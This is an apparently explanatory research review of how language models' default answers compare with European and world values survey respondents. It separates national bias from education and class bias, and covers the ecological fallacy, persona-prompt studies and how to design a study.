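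The balance between country and social variables depends on which questions are used. The ESS includes 21 short descriptions of people, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and respondents say how much each person is like them. One person thinks it is important to be rich, and another believes in caring for nature. When Wightman and colleagues used only these questions, the share that country predicts fell sharply for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and social variables predicted much more than country did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still predicted much more than social variables.

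The full set also includes questions about current political and social issues, such as climate change, trust in the United Nations and fines for companies that pay women less. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to these questions may reflect a country's political climate and media as well as its people's basic values. A Pole and a Dane could both care about equality and still disagree about whether the law should require parents to take equal leave.

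With the same respondents and the same GPT model, a researcher who uses broad questions could conclude that models have mainly a national bias, while another who uses Schwartz's questions could conclude that the bias is mainly social. Neither set of questions is the correct one. Nationality also matters much more for some WVS questions about values than for others, least for science and most for sexuality. Researchers who claim that a model is closer to one nation than another should therefore specify the subjects.

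### Whether the education gap widens in distant countries

The shared-graduate hypothesis predicts the largest education gaps in the countries farthest from the model, while the additive hypothesis predicts similar gaps everywhere. Reweighting cannot test which prediction is correct.

Wightman and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a person's score. The first, linear regression, expresses the additive hypothesis. It adds a fixed amount for each country and a fixed amount for each social trait, so a degree has the same effect in Sweden as in Bulgaria. The second, boosted decision trees, can also learn interactions, such as a degree mattering more in Bulgaria. If such interactions are strong, the trees should predict scores clearly better.

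Using both country and the social variables brought little gain, except for Mistral Large. The researchers described the increase as moderate and concluded that social differences in closeness to the models are probably much the same across Europe.

How strong this evidence is depends on how much the trees should have gained if the shared-graduate hypothesis were true. A simple calculation gives an idea. Let S be the share of individual variation that country alone predicts, and p the share of graduates, which for simplicity is the same in every country. Let k be the size of the country differences among graduates relative to those among non-graduates. If k is 0, graduates in all countries are equally close to the model, as the shared-graduate hypothesis requires. If k is 1, graduates differ between countries as much as non-graduates do, as the additive hypothesis requires. The most that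 a method could gain by letting the effect of a degree vary by country is:

gain = S × p(1 − p)(1 − k)² / (1 − p + pk)²

The table uses S = 18 percent, a typical value for these models, and assumes that 30 percent of people are graduates.

| Country differences among graduates, relative to non-graduates (k) | Possible gain in variation predicted |
|---|---|
| None (0) | 7.7 percentage points |
| A quarter as large (0.25) | 3.5 |
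| Half as large (0.5) | 1.3 |
| Three quarters as large (0.75) | 0.3 |
| Equally large (1) | 0 |

If graduates across Europe were all equally close to a model, the trees could have gained almost 8 points. That would be a large gain relative to combined totals of 28 to 43 percent, but Wightman and colleagues describe only small gains. The strict form of the shared-graduate hypothesis therefore looks unlikely in Europe.

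This test could easily miss a weaker form of convergence. If graduates differed between countries only half as much as non-graduates do, the trees would gain little more than one point. Many people would consider that much convergence important, but it would barely show in this analysis. The trees may also miss part of a small interaction, since they have to learn it from noisy data on 30 countries and 15 variables. Any gain they do make could come from interactions that don't involve education, such as religion mattering more in some countries than in others.

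Comparing the groups' scores directly would be more informative than reporting how much total variation the regressions predict. Wightman and colleagues include a chart of each social group's score in each country, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people, but they base their conclusion about consistency on the regressions. Their code is public and the ESS data are free, so other researchers could calculate how far graduates' answers in each country are from each model's, with margins of error for the differences.

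For Europe, the additive hypothesis currently fits best. The strict national hypothesis fails because social position matters as well as country. Differences in social composition explain little of the gap between countries, and the education gap does not seem to widen enough in countries far from the models to bring their graduates as close to the models as graduates elsewhere. A Bulgarian graduate is probably closer to these models than other Bulgarians are, but farther from them than a Swedish graduate is. The comparison with the Swedish graduate is an inference from the overall pattern. The weakest part of the case for the additive hypothesis is the assumption that the education gap is equal everywhere.

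### Evidence from outside Europe

No study appears to have compared how closely models match graduates and non-graduates by default within countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Arab world. Israel is the only country outside Europe in Wightman and colleagues' data, and its result is unstable. Its average was about 0.02 below the overall mean before reweighting and close to the mean afterwards. When the researchers dropped people with very unusual traits instead of limiting their weights, the average stayed nearer to its original value.

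The missing regions include many of the countries farthest from models in worldwide comparisons, such as Egypt and Myanmar. The shared-graduate hypothesis predicts the largest education gaps in these countries. Most European countries are fairly rich and have many graduates, so an additive pattern among them is weak evidence about countries where only a small minority has been to university.

Some studies come close to the necessary comparison. *The Generation Gap* (2024) ranked models by how close they were to age groups in pairs of countries, including Ethiopia and Nigeria, Indonesia and Malaysia, and Argentina and Brazil. It therefore split national populations outside Europe, but by age rather than education. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* scored individual people in China, but compared them with Americans instead of comparing Chinese people with different levels of schooling.

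*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports WVS results by income. When five models answered without being given an identity to adopt, their average score was 76.2 out of 100 with high-income respondents, 74.6 with middle-income respondents and 76.6 with low-income respondents. These scores show no sign of the bias toward richer people that Wightman and colleagues found in Europe.

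This is weak evidence against a worldwide class bias. Each income group pools people from all the survey's countries, so opposite gradients in different countries could cancel out. Kambhatla and colleagues also had only four to six test examples per group. The choice of model can matter too. In their scores for world regions, which used a different survey about science and health, four of the five models were closer to Western Europe than to Central Africa, but Claude 3.5 was slightly closer to Central Africa.

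Researchers have studied India more, but as a single unit. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models adapted for Indian users and six general ones, using 94 questions on which Indian and American opinion differed. None of the Indian models was significantly closer to the Indian answers. The largest, Sarvam-M, leaned toward the American answers by 22 percent of the maximum possible.

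One of the questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, while 63 percent of Americans and 17 percent of Indians chose that answer. The model is closer to the Americans but much more one-sided than they are. If most Indian graduates also called military rule very bad, the same result would look like a class bias within India. Agarwal and colleagues did not divide the Indian respondents by education and call for more research below the national level.

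Other researchers have instead used education data from these regions to test how well a model imitates a person described in the prompt. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) groups WVS respondents in 59 countries by country, income and education, and *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes Egyptians of different classes and levels of schooling. A model that can imitate a group when prompted may not resemble that group by default.

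Data on what people want from chatbots are especially scarce for the Arab world. PRISM is a dataset of people's preferences among model answers. According to *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025), only 51 of its 1,500 participants lived in the Middle East, and 47 of those lived in Israel.

Opinion surveys have far better coverage. *SimBench* (2025) used the 2023 wave of Afrobarometer, a survey of more than 35 African countries, for another imitation test. It reports that the wave has an average of 52,900 responses per question and records each person's education. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) combines individual records from several survey programmes and converts education to four common levels. Education is known for about 95 percent of the respondents, but income rank for only 52 percent. Researchers could therefore compare graduates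 with non-graduates in most of the world without running a new survey, but they would still have to put the existing surveys' questions to the models.

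## Why persona prompts do not settle the question

Researchers can compare social groups outside Europe by using persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a described person. They might tell the model to answer as a graduate from Cairo, then as a labourer from Aswan, and compare each set of answers with those of real people who fit the description. If the graduate's answers are more accurate, that alone does not show that the model is biased toward graduates.

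### Default views and imitation

This conclusion confuses a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt describes nobody, with its ability to imitate a group that the prompt names. A model that imitated everybody perfectly would be equally accurate for graduates and labourers in every country, even if its default answers matched only Swedish graduates. Persona scores would measure how close the default answers are to each group only if the model ignored the description and gave those answers every time.

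In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, telling a model to answer as the average person from a country moved its answers toward that country's position on the cultural map, but they consistently fell short of it. A persona score therefore depends partly on the model's default answers and partly on how far the prompt moves them, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

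*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 questions about values without a persona (its default answers), then as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas who differed in age and gender. In English, the default answers were closer to the American personas but still far from them. They were 61.5 points from the American average and 111.0 from the Saudi average, and the two averages were 100.3 points apart. Both averages came from JEV's own imitations of Saudis and Americans, so the result does not show which real people its default answers resemble.

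A persona can make the match worse. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared the answers of American WVS respondents with those of two small open models, prompted with and without a description of up to eight traits, including education, occupation and income. The descriptions brought no clear overall improvement and often reduced accuracy. The distortions were concentrated in a few questions and in groups with few respondents. If a model imitates a small group badly, the description may be the cause, and the model's default answers might have matched the group better.

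### An early test in Egypt and the United States

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* was an early attempt to break down such results by class and education. The researchers paired 303 Egyptian respondents to the WVS with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to four models, including GPT-3.5 and a model adapted for Arabic, and asked 30 questions in English and Arabic. They scored each answer against the real respondent's, giving partial credit for close answers on ordered scales.

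The models averaged 59.1 out of 100 for the Americans and 47.2 for the Egyptians. A different mix of classes or education levels cannot explain this gap, because of the pairing. But the researchers left out every question on which the paired Egyptian and American agreed, which makes the two countries look more different than they are. With those answers included, the averages are 58.5 and 50.7, and the gap shrinks by about a third.

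Accuracy rose with social class and education, and it was higher for men and for older people. A class bias in the models could explain the class and education results, but so could greater disagreement within some groups, which would make any one member harder to predict. Only seven of the 303 personas had a low level of education, so the education comparison is mostly between middle and higher levels. The group results also average over both countries, all four models and both languages, so they do not show whether the models imitated educated Egyptians as well as educated Americans. Because every prompt described a person, the study did not measure the models' default views.

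In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to reason about cultural context, socioeconomic background and personal experience before it answered. Its average score for Egypt rose from 48.3 to 51.0, and accuracy became more even across classes and education levels. The model had not changed, so the earlier differences between groups were at least partly due to how well the original prompt worked for each group.

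### How much the country name contributes

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested which details in a persona affect the results. "Silicon sampling" means using a language model to simulate survey respondents. Wang took 685 people from each of the 30 countries in the eleventh round of the ESS and described each person to two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Wang then asked the models 42 of the survey's questions. The full description had 20 details, including education, income, main activity and political orientation.

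For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country means with the real ones. The table shows the median over all questions for Qwen.

| Details in the prompt | Median correlation between simulated and real country means |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same three and the country name | 0.52 |
| Country name alone | 0.52 |
| Full description | 0.44 |
| Full description without country name or region | 0.34 |

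After adding the country name, Wang added each other group of details separately to the short description and also removed each one separately from the full description, because in a single fixed order the apparent effect of each group could depend on what came before it. No other group had an effect close to that of the country name. Education, main activity and income, the details that a test of class bias relies on, lowered the correlation when added together, and household income seemed to account for nearly all of the fall.

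Within each country, differences among the simulated people also barely matched differences among the real ones. The median correlation between a real person's answer and the simulated one was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on age, gender, years of education, income and left-right position reached 0.21. When Wang ran the same prompts twice, 95 percent of the variation among simulated compatriots was random, so any difference between a simulated Polish graduate and a simulated Polish labourer was mostly due to chance. The answer format was part of the problem, but labelling the ends of the scale in words raised the correlation only to 0.079, on a subset of 22 questions.

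Wang then replaced the country in every respondent's description with a false one and changed nothing else. On the 29 questions whose scales ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 when the description gave the true country, 0.40 when it gave none and 0.34 when it gave a false one. The country name affected the answers, since a false name lowered the correlation more than omitting the name did.

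However, the answers matched the falsely named countries only slightly better than the real ones. If the model had copied the average of whatever country the prompt named, its answers should have matched the falsely named countries about as well as answers to prompts with the true name matched the real countries. The other details in the description may have weakened the effect of the false name, because they still contained traces of the real country. A statistical model could identify the real country from the description without its name 29 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent by guessing.

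Wang concludes that the country name works as a "country-level assumption" that further details do not correct. The assumption could come from survey results in the training data or from national stereotypes, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these sources.

### How the same error returns

Persona scores for a model like this can repeat the error in the country scores. In the invented shared-graduate population, the model answers 8 by default, as graduates do in countries A, B and C. Suppose that when a prompt names a country, the model gives that country's mean, whatever the person's education. The table compares the model's default answers and its answers to prompts that name a country with people's answers.

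| Distance from the model's answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer to graduates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default answer to non-graduates | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Persona answer to graduates | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Persona answer to non-graduates | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model's default answers match graduates perfectly in all three countries. Yet for graduates, the persona test gives distances of 0.6, 2.1 and 4.5, the same as the country scores that the researcher wanted to check. The test also makes the model look better at representing non-graduates, because they dominate each country's mean. A researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model has a national bias and no bias toward the educated.

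The pattern is less simple in larger models given richer descriptions. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on 14,000 ESS respondents, using prompts that included each respondent's personal values. These values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third for the real respondents, and country had correspondingly less influence. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* likewise found that adding nationality made a large difference when personas included only social traits, but a modest one when they already included values.

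The country name may dominate the model's answers mainly when the prompt contains little else about a person's opinions, as in "a graduate from Cairo." Adding the person's values would make the answers more accurate, but the researcher would then be supplying much of what the test was supposed to find out.

Richer descriptions also account for too much of the variation in models' answers, 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as in real respondents' answers in *Answering the persona, not the person*. The models gave close to the typical answer for each profile, while real people with the same profile disagreed. Differences between simulated groups can be too large or too small, so a difference between education levels in simulated answers cannot be used as an estimate of the real one.

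### Different countries and different wordings

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* has the widest coverage of these persona studies. It divides WVS respondents in 59 countries into 2,420 groups, each defined by country and two of four traits: gender, age, education and income. Nine open models answered 160 questions as members of each group. The researchers then averaged the results for the 34 to 47 groups in each country into one accuracy score, which removed the distinctions between groups. They acknowledge that country-level analysis hides differences within countries.

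Models were more accurate at imitating people from richer countries with more internet use, while Egypt, Jordan and Iraq scored low. Each group counts equally in its country's score, so having more graduates does little to raise a rich country's score. But the country scores do not show whether the models imitated Egyptian graduates better than they imitated other Egyptians.

The study also compared the human groups with each other. When two groups differed only in country, their answers diverged by an average of 0.478, on a scale where 0 means identical. The figure was 0.288 for groups that differed only in education and 0.281 for those that differed only in income. Some groups had as few as 11 people, so chance accounts for part of each figure. The comparison suggests that people's answers depend more on country than on education overall, which is evidence against the shared-graduate hypothesis.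 It does not show whether graduates differ less between countries than non-graduates do.

Two other results show how easily persona accuracy changes. Giving one of the models, GLM-4-9B, a group's real answers to three related questions nearly halved the relative spread of its country scores. Its default views had not changed, so much of the original spread must have come from missing information about the groups. Qwen2.5-72B had to choose between freedom and security as a person from Jordan, where 90 percent of people choose security. It gave freedom a probability of 100 percent when prompted in English, but gave security 79 percent when prompted in Arabic.

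The form of the prompt also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 country-language combinations. One prompt said that the user was from the country, another told the model to answer as if it were from there, and a third asked how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of the country's people, compared with its default answers in English. The default distances ranged from 0.31 to 0.37.

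| Model | User from the country | Persona from the country | Prediction about someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the distance by about a fifth, while the persona prompt reduced it by less than a tenth. The distance could not fall to zero because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the whole range of human answers. GPT-5.4 could evidently answer more accurately about a country than its persona answers suggested, so a low persona score may result from the wording of the request even when the model has useful information about the group.

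However, the wording made little difference for Claude, and Wang detected no difference between the two forms in how well Qwen 2.5-7B matched individuals. Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts named only a country, so their results do not show whether the same wording would work best for graduates and labourers.

### What persona tests can show

Persona tests are the right way to measure how well a model imitates people, which matters to anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with simulated ones. A company that simulates Egyptian labourers needs to know whether the simulated answers resemble those of real Egyptian labourers, and the model's default views are irrelevant to that. The company should also check whether a simpler method would do better. In Wang's study, averaging the real results of neighbouring countries gave a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale, compared with 18 percent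 for the main Qwen simulation.

Researchers can also use personas to study how a model portrays social groups. For Egypt and Sweden, they could measure the gap in survey answers between simulated graduates and non-graduates, then compare it with the real gap in each country. If the simulated gaps were equal and the real ones were not, the model would be portraying the effect of education as more uniform across the two countries than it is. This would be a finding about how the model portrays Egyptians and Swedes, and only the survey data would show how the real groups differ.

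Adding a run without a persona would let researchers compare a model's persona answers with its default answers. They could apply Asseri and Asseri's method to education and measure whether the default answers are nearer to those of the model's simulated graduates or simulated non-graduates in each country. Default answers closer to the simulated graduates' would be a reason to suspect an education bias. Confirming it would require comparing the default answers with those of real graduates and non-graduates, since the simulated ones may be caricatures.

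## When a national average is the right comparison

Suppose Egypt's education ministry plans to put a chatbot in public schools and wants to know how far the model's answers about family, religion and authority are from the Egyptian public's views. A country-level alignment score measures this directly. A finding that the model's answers are far from the Egyptian average holds whether the model resembles Swedes, graduates everywhere or no particular group. DeepSeek-R1's low score for Egypt in Liu and colleagues' comparison is such a finding, and the ecological fallacy objection gives no reason to doubt it.

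A large distance from a country's mean even supports a conclusion about individuals. Let m be the model's answer to a question, aᵢ the answer of respondent i, and ā the country mean. Then:

average of |m − aᵢ| ≥ |m − ā|

A model's average distance from a country's respondents is at least its distance from their mean, and the two are equal if all the respondents are on the same side of the model's answer. In the invented country C, the mean is 3.5 and the model answers 8, so the model is at least 4.5 points from C's people on average, however much their answers vary. A small distance from the mean doesn't show that a model is close to individuals, because it can match the mean of a divided country and still be far from everybody in it. Country means are therefore better evidence that a model is far from a public than that it is close to one, but the usual conclusion that models have Western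 values relies on closeness.

Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, object to critics who cite the ecological fallacy as if it discredited every national average. Robinson showed only that a relationship at one level may not hold at another. Social scientists have long used income per head and average fertility to describe countries, and Inglehart and Welzel argue that average attitudes are just as legitimate. A country's average income describes its economy even if hardly anyone there earns that amount.

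A national average also has to be reasonably stable to be a useful benchmark. Inglehart and Welzel found that countries' scores on the two axes of the cultural map correlated at .95 and .92 between successive survey waves. Different surveys also gave similar results. In 22 countries, the share of people who said they never or practically never attend religious services differed by an average of only 3.5 percentage points between the 1999 values surveys and the 2002 European Social Survey.

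The correlations show that countries kept their relative positions, but a language model's distance from each country can still change if all the countries move in the same direction. Religious attendance is also unusually steady, whereas Inglehart and Welzel acknowledge that most survey questions about attitudes measure passing opinions, which would not work as social indicators. A score based on topical questions describes the public only at the time of the survey.

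### Sorting the claims

The table sorts some common claims by whether country means can support them.

| Claim | Do country means support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers are far from the Egyptian average | Yes | The score measures this |
| The new version is closer to the Egyptian average than the old one | Yes | The benchmark is the same for both |
| The averages of rich countries tend to be closer to the model | Yes, as a description | The claim is about countries |
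| The model is closer to individual Americans than to individual Egyptians, on average | No | The answer also depends on how much people in each country disagree |
| The model shares the values of Westerners | No | It could match graduates everywhere |
| American graduates are closer to the model than Egyptian graduates | No | A country mean says little about its graduates |
| The model answers this way because of its English training text | They cannot address it | Other causes could produce the same answers |
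| The model answers this way because of its developers' values | They cannot address it | Other causes could produce the same answers |

The supported claims hold only for the questions, prompts and survey years in the study. They also don't determine what anyone should do about the distance. For example, a ministry might want a chatbot to be more tolerant of minorities than the public is.

Claims about whose values a model shares need answers from individuals, because they concern which people the model resembles. But even a perfect score for every person would describe only the finished model's answers, not what caused them. Evidence about causes has to come from changes in how developers build a model, such as the difference Santurkar and colleagues found between OpenAI's base models and those it had trained on human feedback.

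A single paper can contain all three kinds of claim, as Tao and colleagues' does, although their data directly support only the distances.

### The quarrel over trust and democracy

Political scientists argued about a similar inference two decades ago, using the same survey. Ronald Inglehart, one of the two researchers the cultural map is named after, had proposed that trust in other people, satisfaction with life and opposition to revolutionary change form a "civic culture" that helps sustain democracy. Across countries in the WVS, the share of people who trusted others correlated at .72 with the number of years democratic institutions had functioned without interruption.

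Seligson (2002), in *The Renaissance of Political Culture or the Renaissance of the Ecological Fallacy?*, added 17 Latin American countries and replaced years of democracy with current ratings of how democratic each country was. Across the resulting 54 countries, trust still correlated with democracy, but the relationship disappeared when Seligson controlled for income per head. Without the rich countries of northern Europe and North America, the correlation was slightly negative and statistically insignificant. This part of Seligson's criticism is about confounding, and Seligson could make it using country averages alone.

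Seligson based his charge of ecological fallacy on the individual data. He reasoned that if trust helps sustain democracy, trusting people should support democracy more than distrustful people in the same country do. In 11 of the 17 Latin American countries, trusting others did not correlate significantly with preferring democracy. The highest correlation, in Honduras, was only .15.

Seligson then tested whether the three civic attitudes predicted support for government repression of civil liberties in six Central American countries, controlling for education. Only seven of the 18 estimates were significant, and six of those were in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. More educated people were less supportive of repression in all six countries, although the difference was significant in only three. Seligson asked how a political culture could produce democracy if not through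 individuals, and argued that anyone making a claim about countries has to explain such a discrepancy.

Inglehart and Welzel replied in *Political culture and democracy* (2003) that Seligson had confused support for democracy with democracy itself. All Peruvians live under the same national institutions, so a comparison among Peruvians cannot show whether trust affects those institutions. Seligson had instead used each person's opinion of democracy, which is only weakly related to whether a country is democratic. Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel (2017) cite earlier findings of 80 to 90 percent support for democracy in undemocratic countries such as Zimbabwe, Azerbaijan and Morocco. In a 2005 book chapter, *Individual-Level Values and System-Level Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel called the societal level the "only possible level" for analysing how mass attitudes affect democracy.

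Some properties belong only to groups. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, repeats the example of a hung jury, which is indecisive because its members are very decisive and disagree. Interviewing the jurors individually would reveal no indecision. Similarly, the weak correlations among individual Latin Americans do not refute a relationship between trust and democracy across countries.

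But choosing the right level of analysis does not establish a cause. In *Democracy by Demand*, Dahlum and Knutsen later tested whether self-expression values, which Inglehart and Welzel had come to emphasise, lead to democracy. They found no support for a causal effect and suggested that people may gradually learn these values by living in a democracy. In *Democracy without Democratic Values*, Teorell and Hadenius (2006) found that the supporting evidence disappeared when they measured democracy differently, controlled for a broader index of modernisation, or used only the central component of the values index. Inglehart and Welzel were right that their claim concerned countries, but testing it still involved the usual problems of comparing a few dozen countries that differ in many ways.

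### Where language models fit

Claims about a language model's distance from a public resemble those on Inglehart and Welzel's side of the argument. The Egyptian average is a property of Egypt, like its institutions. The model's distance from that average would be the same even if many Egyptians agreed with the model.

Claims about whose values a model shares are closer to Seligson's side of the debate. Only a country can be a democracy, but closeness to a model is a property of individuals, since one Egyptian can be closer to a model than another. Wightman and colleagues measured it at that level. Researchers who say that a model resembles Westerners because they are Western therefore cannot reply that their claim is only about countries.

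Seligson's method also suits language models better than it suited democracy. Seligson had to substitute opinions about democracy for democracy itself, which gave Inglehart and Welzel their best argument. Studies of language models need no such substitute, because the same questions and model answers can be used to score a model's alignment with a country or with a person.

A few claims about language models concern only countries. Censorship, for example, applies to a whole country, so it is sensible to study its effects by comparing countries, as Qi and colleagues did with ratings of internet freedom. But countries with a free internet also tend to be rich and democratic, so confounding remains a serious problem, as it was in Seligson's regression.

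### Robinson's data with the states put back

Critics of national averages can make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real group-level effect because individual data do not show it. Epidemiologists call this the individualistic fallacy. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, give the example of a sexually transmitted infection. A person's risk depends on their own behaviour and on how common the infection is in the population. Researchers who studied a single town could easily conclude that only behaviour matters, because the infection is equally common for everyone there.

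The term has caused some confusion. Seligson used it for treating a sum of individual attitudes as a property of a society, and accused Inglehart of doing this. In *Mass Beliefs and Democratic Institutions* (2009), Welzel and Inglehart used it for inferring what happens among societies from what happens among individuals, and said their critics had done this. The second meaning applies here.

Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, showed what an analysis of individuals alone can miss by returning to the 1930 census data on illiteracy. They used a multilevel model, a type of regression that estimates the effects of people's own traits and of the places where they live at the same time. The individual trait had three categories: native-born white, foreign-born white and Black. At the state level, the researchers recorded whether a state had Jim Crow laws that segregated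 its schools. In outline, the model was:

log odds of illiteracy = effect of the person's group + effect of the state's segregation laws on that group + remaining effect of the state on that group

The log odds are the logarithm of the number of illiterate people divided by the number of literate people.

When the analysis accounted for states, the associations between illiteracy and race or birthplace became considerably weaker. Part of the national difference in illiteracy between Black and white Americans therefore came from where they lived. Robinson's individual correlation correctly described the whole country, but it combined the effects of people's race with those of their states.

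States with segregated schools had more illiteracy among both Black and white people, and Subramanian and colleagues found the strongest effect among Black people. The same individual trait was therefore associated with different outcomes in different places. Apart from differences in segregation laws, illiteracy varied most between states among native-born whites and least among foreign-born whites. It probably varied least among foreign-born whites because many immigrants were past school age when they arrived, so their literacy depended less on the state they lived in.

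The result seems fairly robust. According to Subramanian and colleagues' *Response* (2009), a commentator, Oakes, added more individual socioeconomic variables and reached the same finding. The data still do not prove that the laws caused the whole difference, because the states that had them were mostly in the South and were poorer and more rural than many others.

An ecological correlation can mislead about one group and still reveal something real about another. Harvard Medical School's report on the study includes an example by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace received a larger share of the vote in regions with more Black residents. Inferring that Black people voted for Wallace would be the ecological fallacy, because Black voters were less likely than others to support him. White voters must therefore have been more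 likely to support him when they lived in these regions, and anyone who dismissed the regional pattern because of the individual data would miss this.

### What a country can do to all its people

Schools, news media and laws can affect everyone in a country, whatever their education. In the invented additive population, a researcher who surveyed only C would find the difference that education makes but not the larger one between the countries. Santurkar and colleagues used American polls, which also can't show differences between countries.

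National politics, media and law could also explain why reweighting did so little to narrow the gaps between European countries in Wightman and colleagues' study. Unlike Subramanian and colleagues, who could test a specific law, Wightman and colleagues could not separate these influences from one another.

Inglehart and Welzel considered whether university graduates everywhere have similar values, an idea close to the shared-graduate hypothesis, and concluded that the reality was very different. Using WVS data from 2005 to 2007, they plotted people with and without a university education separately on the cultural map for the two most populous countries in each cultural zone. Highly educated Chinese people were far from highly educated Japanese people and even farther from highly educated people of other nationalities. Highly educated Americans were closer to less educated Americans than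 to highly educated Europeans.

If graduates' average positions differ this much, no model can match all of them on the map. This is strong evidence against the strict shared-graduate hypothesis for these countries, although it is about two decades old and covers only large countries. Each position also combines answers to ten questions, so graduates in different countries could still agree on a single question, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. Inglehart and Welzel go too far when they say that national differences "dwarf" those within societies. That may be true of the averages of large groups, but individual answers to most survey questions vary more within countries than between them.

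National context would matter even if the shared-graduate hypothesis were true. In the invented population that fits this hypothesis, non-graduates in A and C differ by four points. Something about the countries must explain that difference, and it affects the nine in ten people in C who are not graduates. The country score would misrepresent C's graduates but still reflect a real difference between the countries.

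The context could also affect some groups more than others, as the segregation laws did. Graduates who studied abroad might resemble the immigrants in the 1930 census, with views that depend less on the country where they now live. The views of graduates from a university whose curriculum the government controls might depend more on the country.

### Warnings in research on national culture

Management researchers have debated these problems for decades, mainly over Hofstede's cultural dimensions and those of GLOBE, a later international study of culture and leadership. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, separate three errors that people often call the ecological fallacy:

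- The structural fallacy is the one that Robinson demonstrated with the illiteracy figures.
- The averaging fallacy is to assume that every member of a group has its average characteristics.
- The measurement fallacy is to describe individuals with a scale that works only for groups.

Hofstede's scale of power distance, or acceptance of unequal power, illustrates the measurement fallacy. The answers to its three questions had an average absolute correlation of 0.50 across 53 countries, but only 0.05 among individuals. A person's answer to one question therefore barely predicts their answers to the others, and the scale does not measure a trait of individuals. Calling an individual Egyptian "traditional" because of Egypt's position on Nguyen and Ahmad's map could repeat this error, since they derived the map's axes from national averages.

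Hofstede and GLOBE both warned readers against applying their national scores to individuals. Brewer and Venaik found the error in five articles from leading journals in management, marketing, accounting and related fields. They chose the articles as examples, which do not show how common the error was but do show that it could pass peer review long after the warnings. McSweeney adds that popular textbooks on business research methods largely ignored the problem, and agrees with Brewer and Venaik that Hofstede and GLOBE did not follow their own advice. Language-model papers may acknowledge that opinions vary within countries with just as little effect if they then describe a nation's values as if its people shared them.

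McSweeney also criticises a stronger claim, that national culture causes individuals' behaviour. People in Germany drive on the right because the law requires it, so this uniformity does not show that they share a set of values. A national pattern in survey answers could similarly reflect what a government permits people to say. A report of how far a model is from the recorded answers could still be correct, but this would undermine the claim that the distance measures a difference in values.

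The distinction between these errors also matters when a developer acts on a valid country score. Suppose a company learns that its model answers 8 while the average in C is 3.5, and makes the model answer 3.5 to every user from C. In the shared-graduate population, the model's distance from non-graduates falls from 5 points to 0.5, so most people in C get answers much closer to their own views. But its distance from graduates, whom it used to match exactly, rises from zero to 4.5.

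## Designing and reporting a comparison that separates class from nation

A study that separates class from nation can use the same survey file and the same model answers as an ordinary country score. Its six steps are to state the claim, obtain individual survey records, score the model against each respondent, compare graduates across countries, fit a regression, and report the result.

### From a claim to individual scores

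A testable claim specifies which groups of people are being compared, as in "the model is closer to Swedish graduates than to Egyptian graduates" or "within Egypt, the model is closer to graduates than to other people". "The model is Western" doesn't specify any groups. Researchers should pre-register the comparison by writing down the claim, the questions, the prompt and the definition of a graduate before they see any answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recommend pre-registration in *Randomness, Not Representation* because small choices of method can change which culture a model seems to resemble.

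The survey file must include each respondent's country, answers, education and survey weight. Education is harder to compare across countries than age or sex because qualifications differ. Ortmanns and Schneider (2016), in *Can we assess representativeness of cross-national surveys using the education variable?*, checked six surveys from 2008 to 2012 against the European Union's Labour Force Survey. In the median country, 9 to 11 percent of European Social Survey respondents would have had to move to another education level for the two surveys to agree, compared with 25 percent in the United Kingdom and 23 percent in Poland. Differences in the surveys' education questions and coding could explain most of the largest discrepancies. In one Austrian survey, about half the respondents would have had to move, probably because the national team had used an outdated coding scheme.

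Errors in recording education can make a shared-graduate pattern look partly national. In the invented shared-graduate population, graduates answer 8 everywhere, while non-graduates answer 7 in A and 3 in C. If a fifth of the people recorded as graduates have no degree, the recorded graduates average 7.8 in A and 7.0 in C. Graduates in the two countries then seem to disagree, although their views are identical. Researchers should compare the share of graduates in each sample with official figures, and repeat the analysis with a stricter definition of a graduate.

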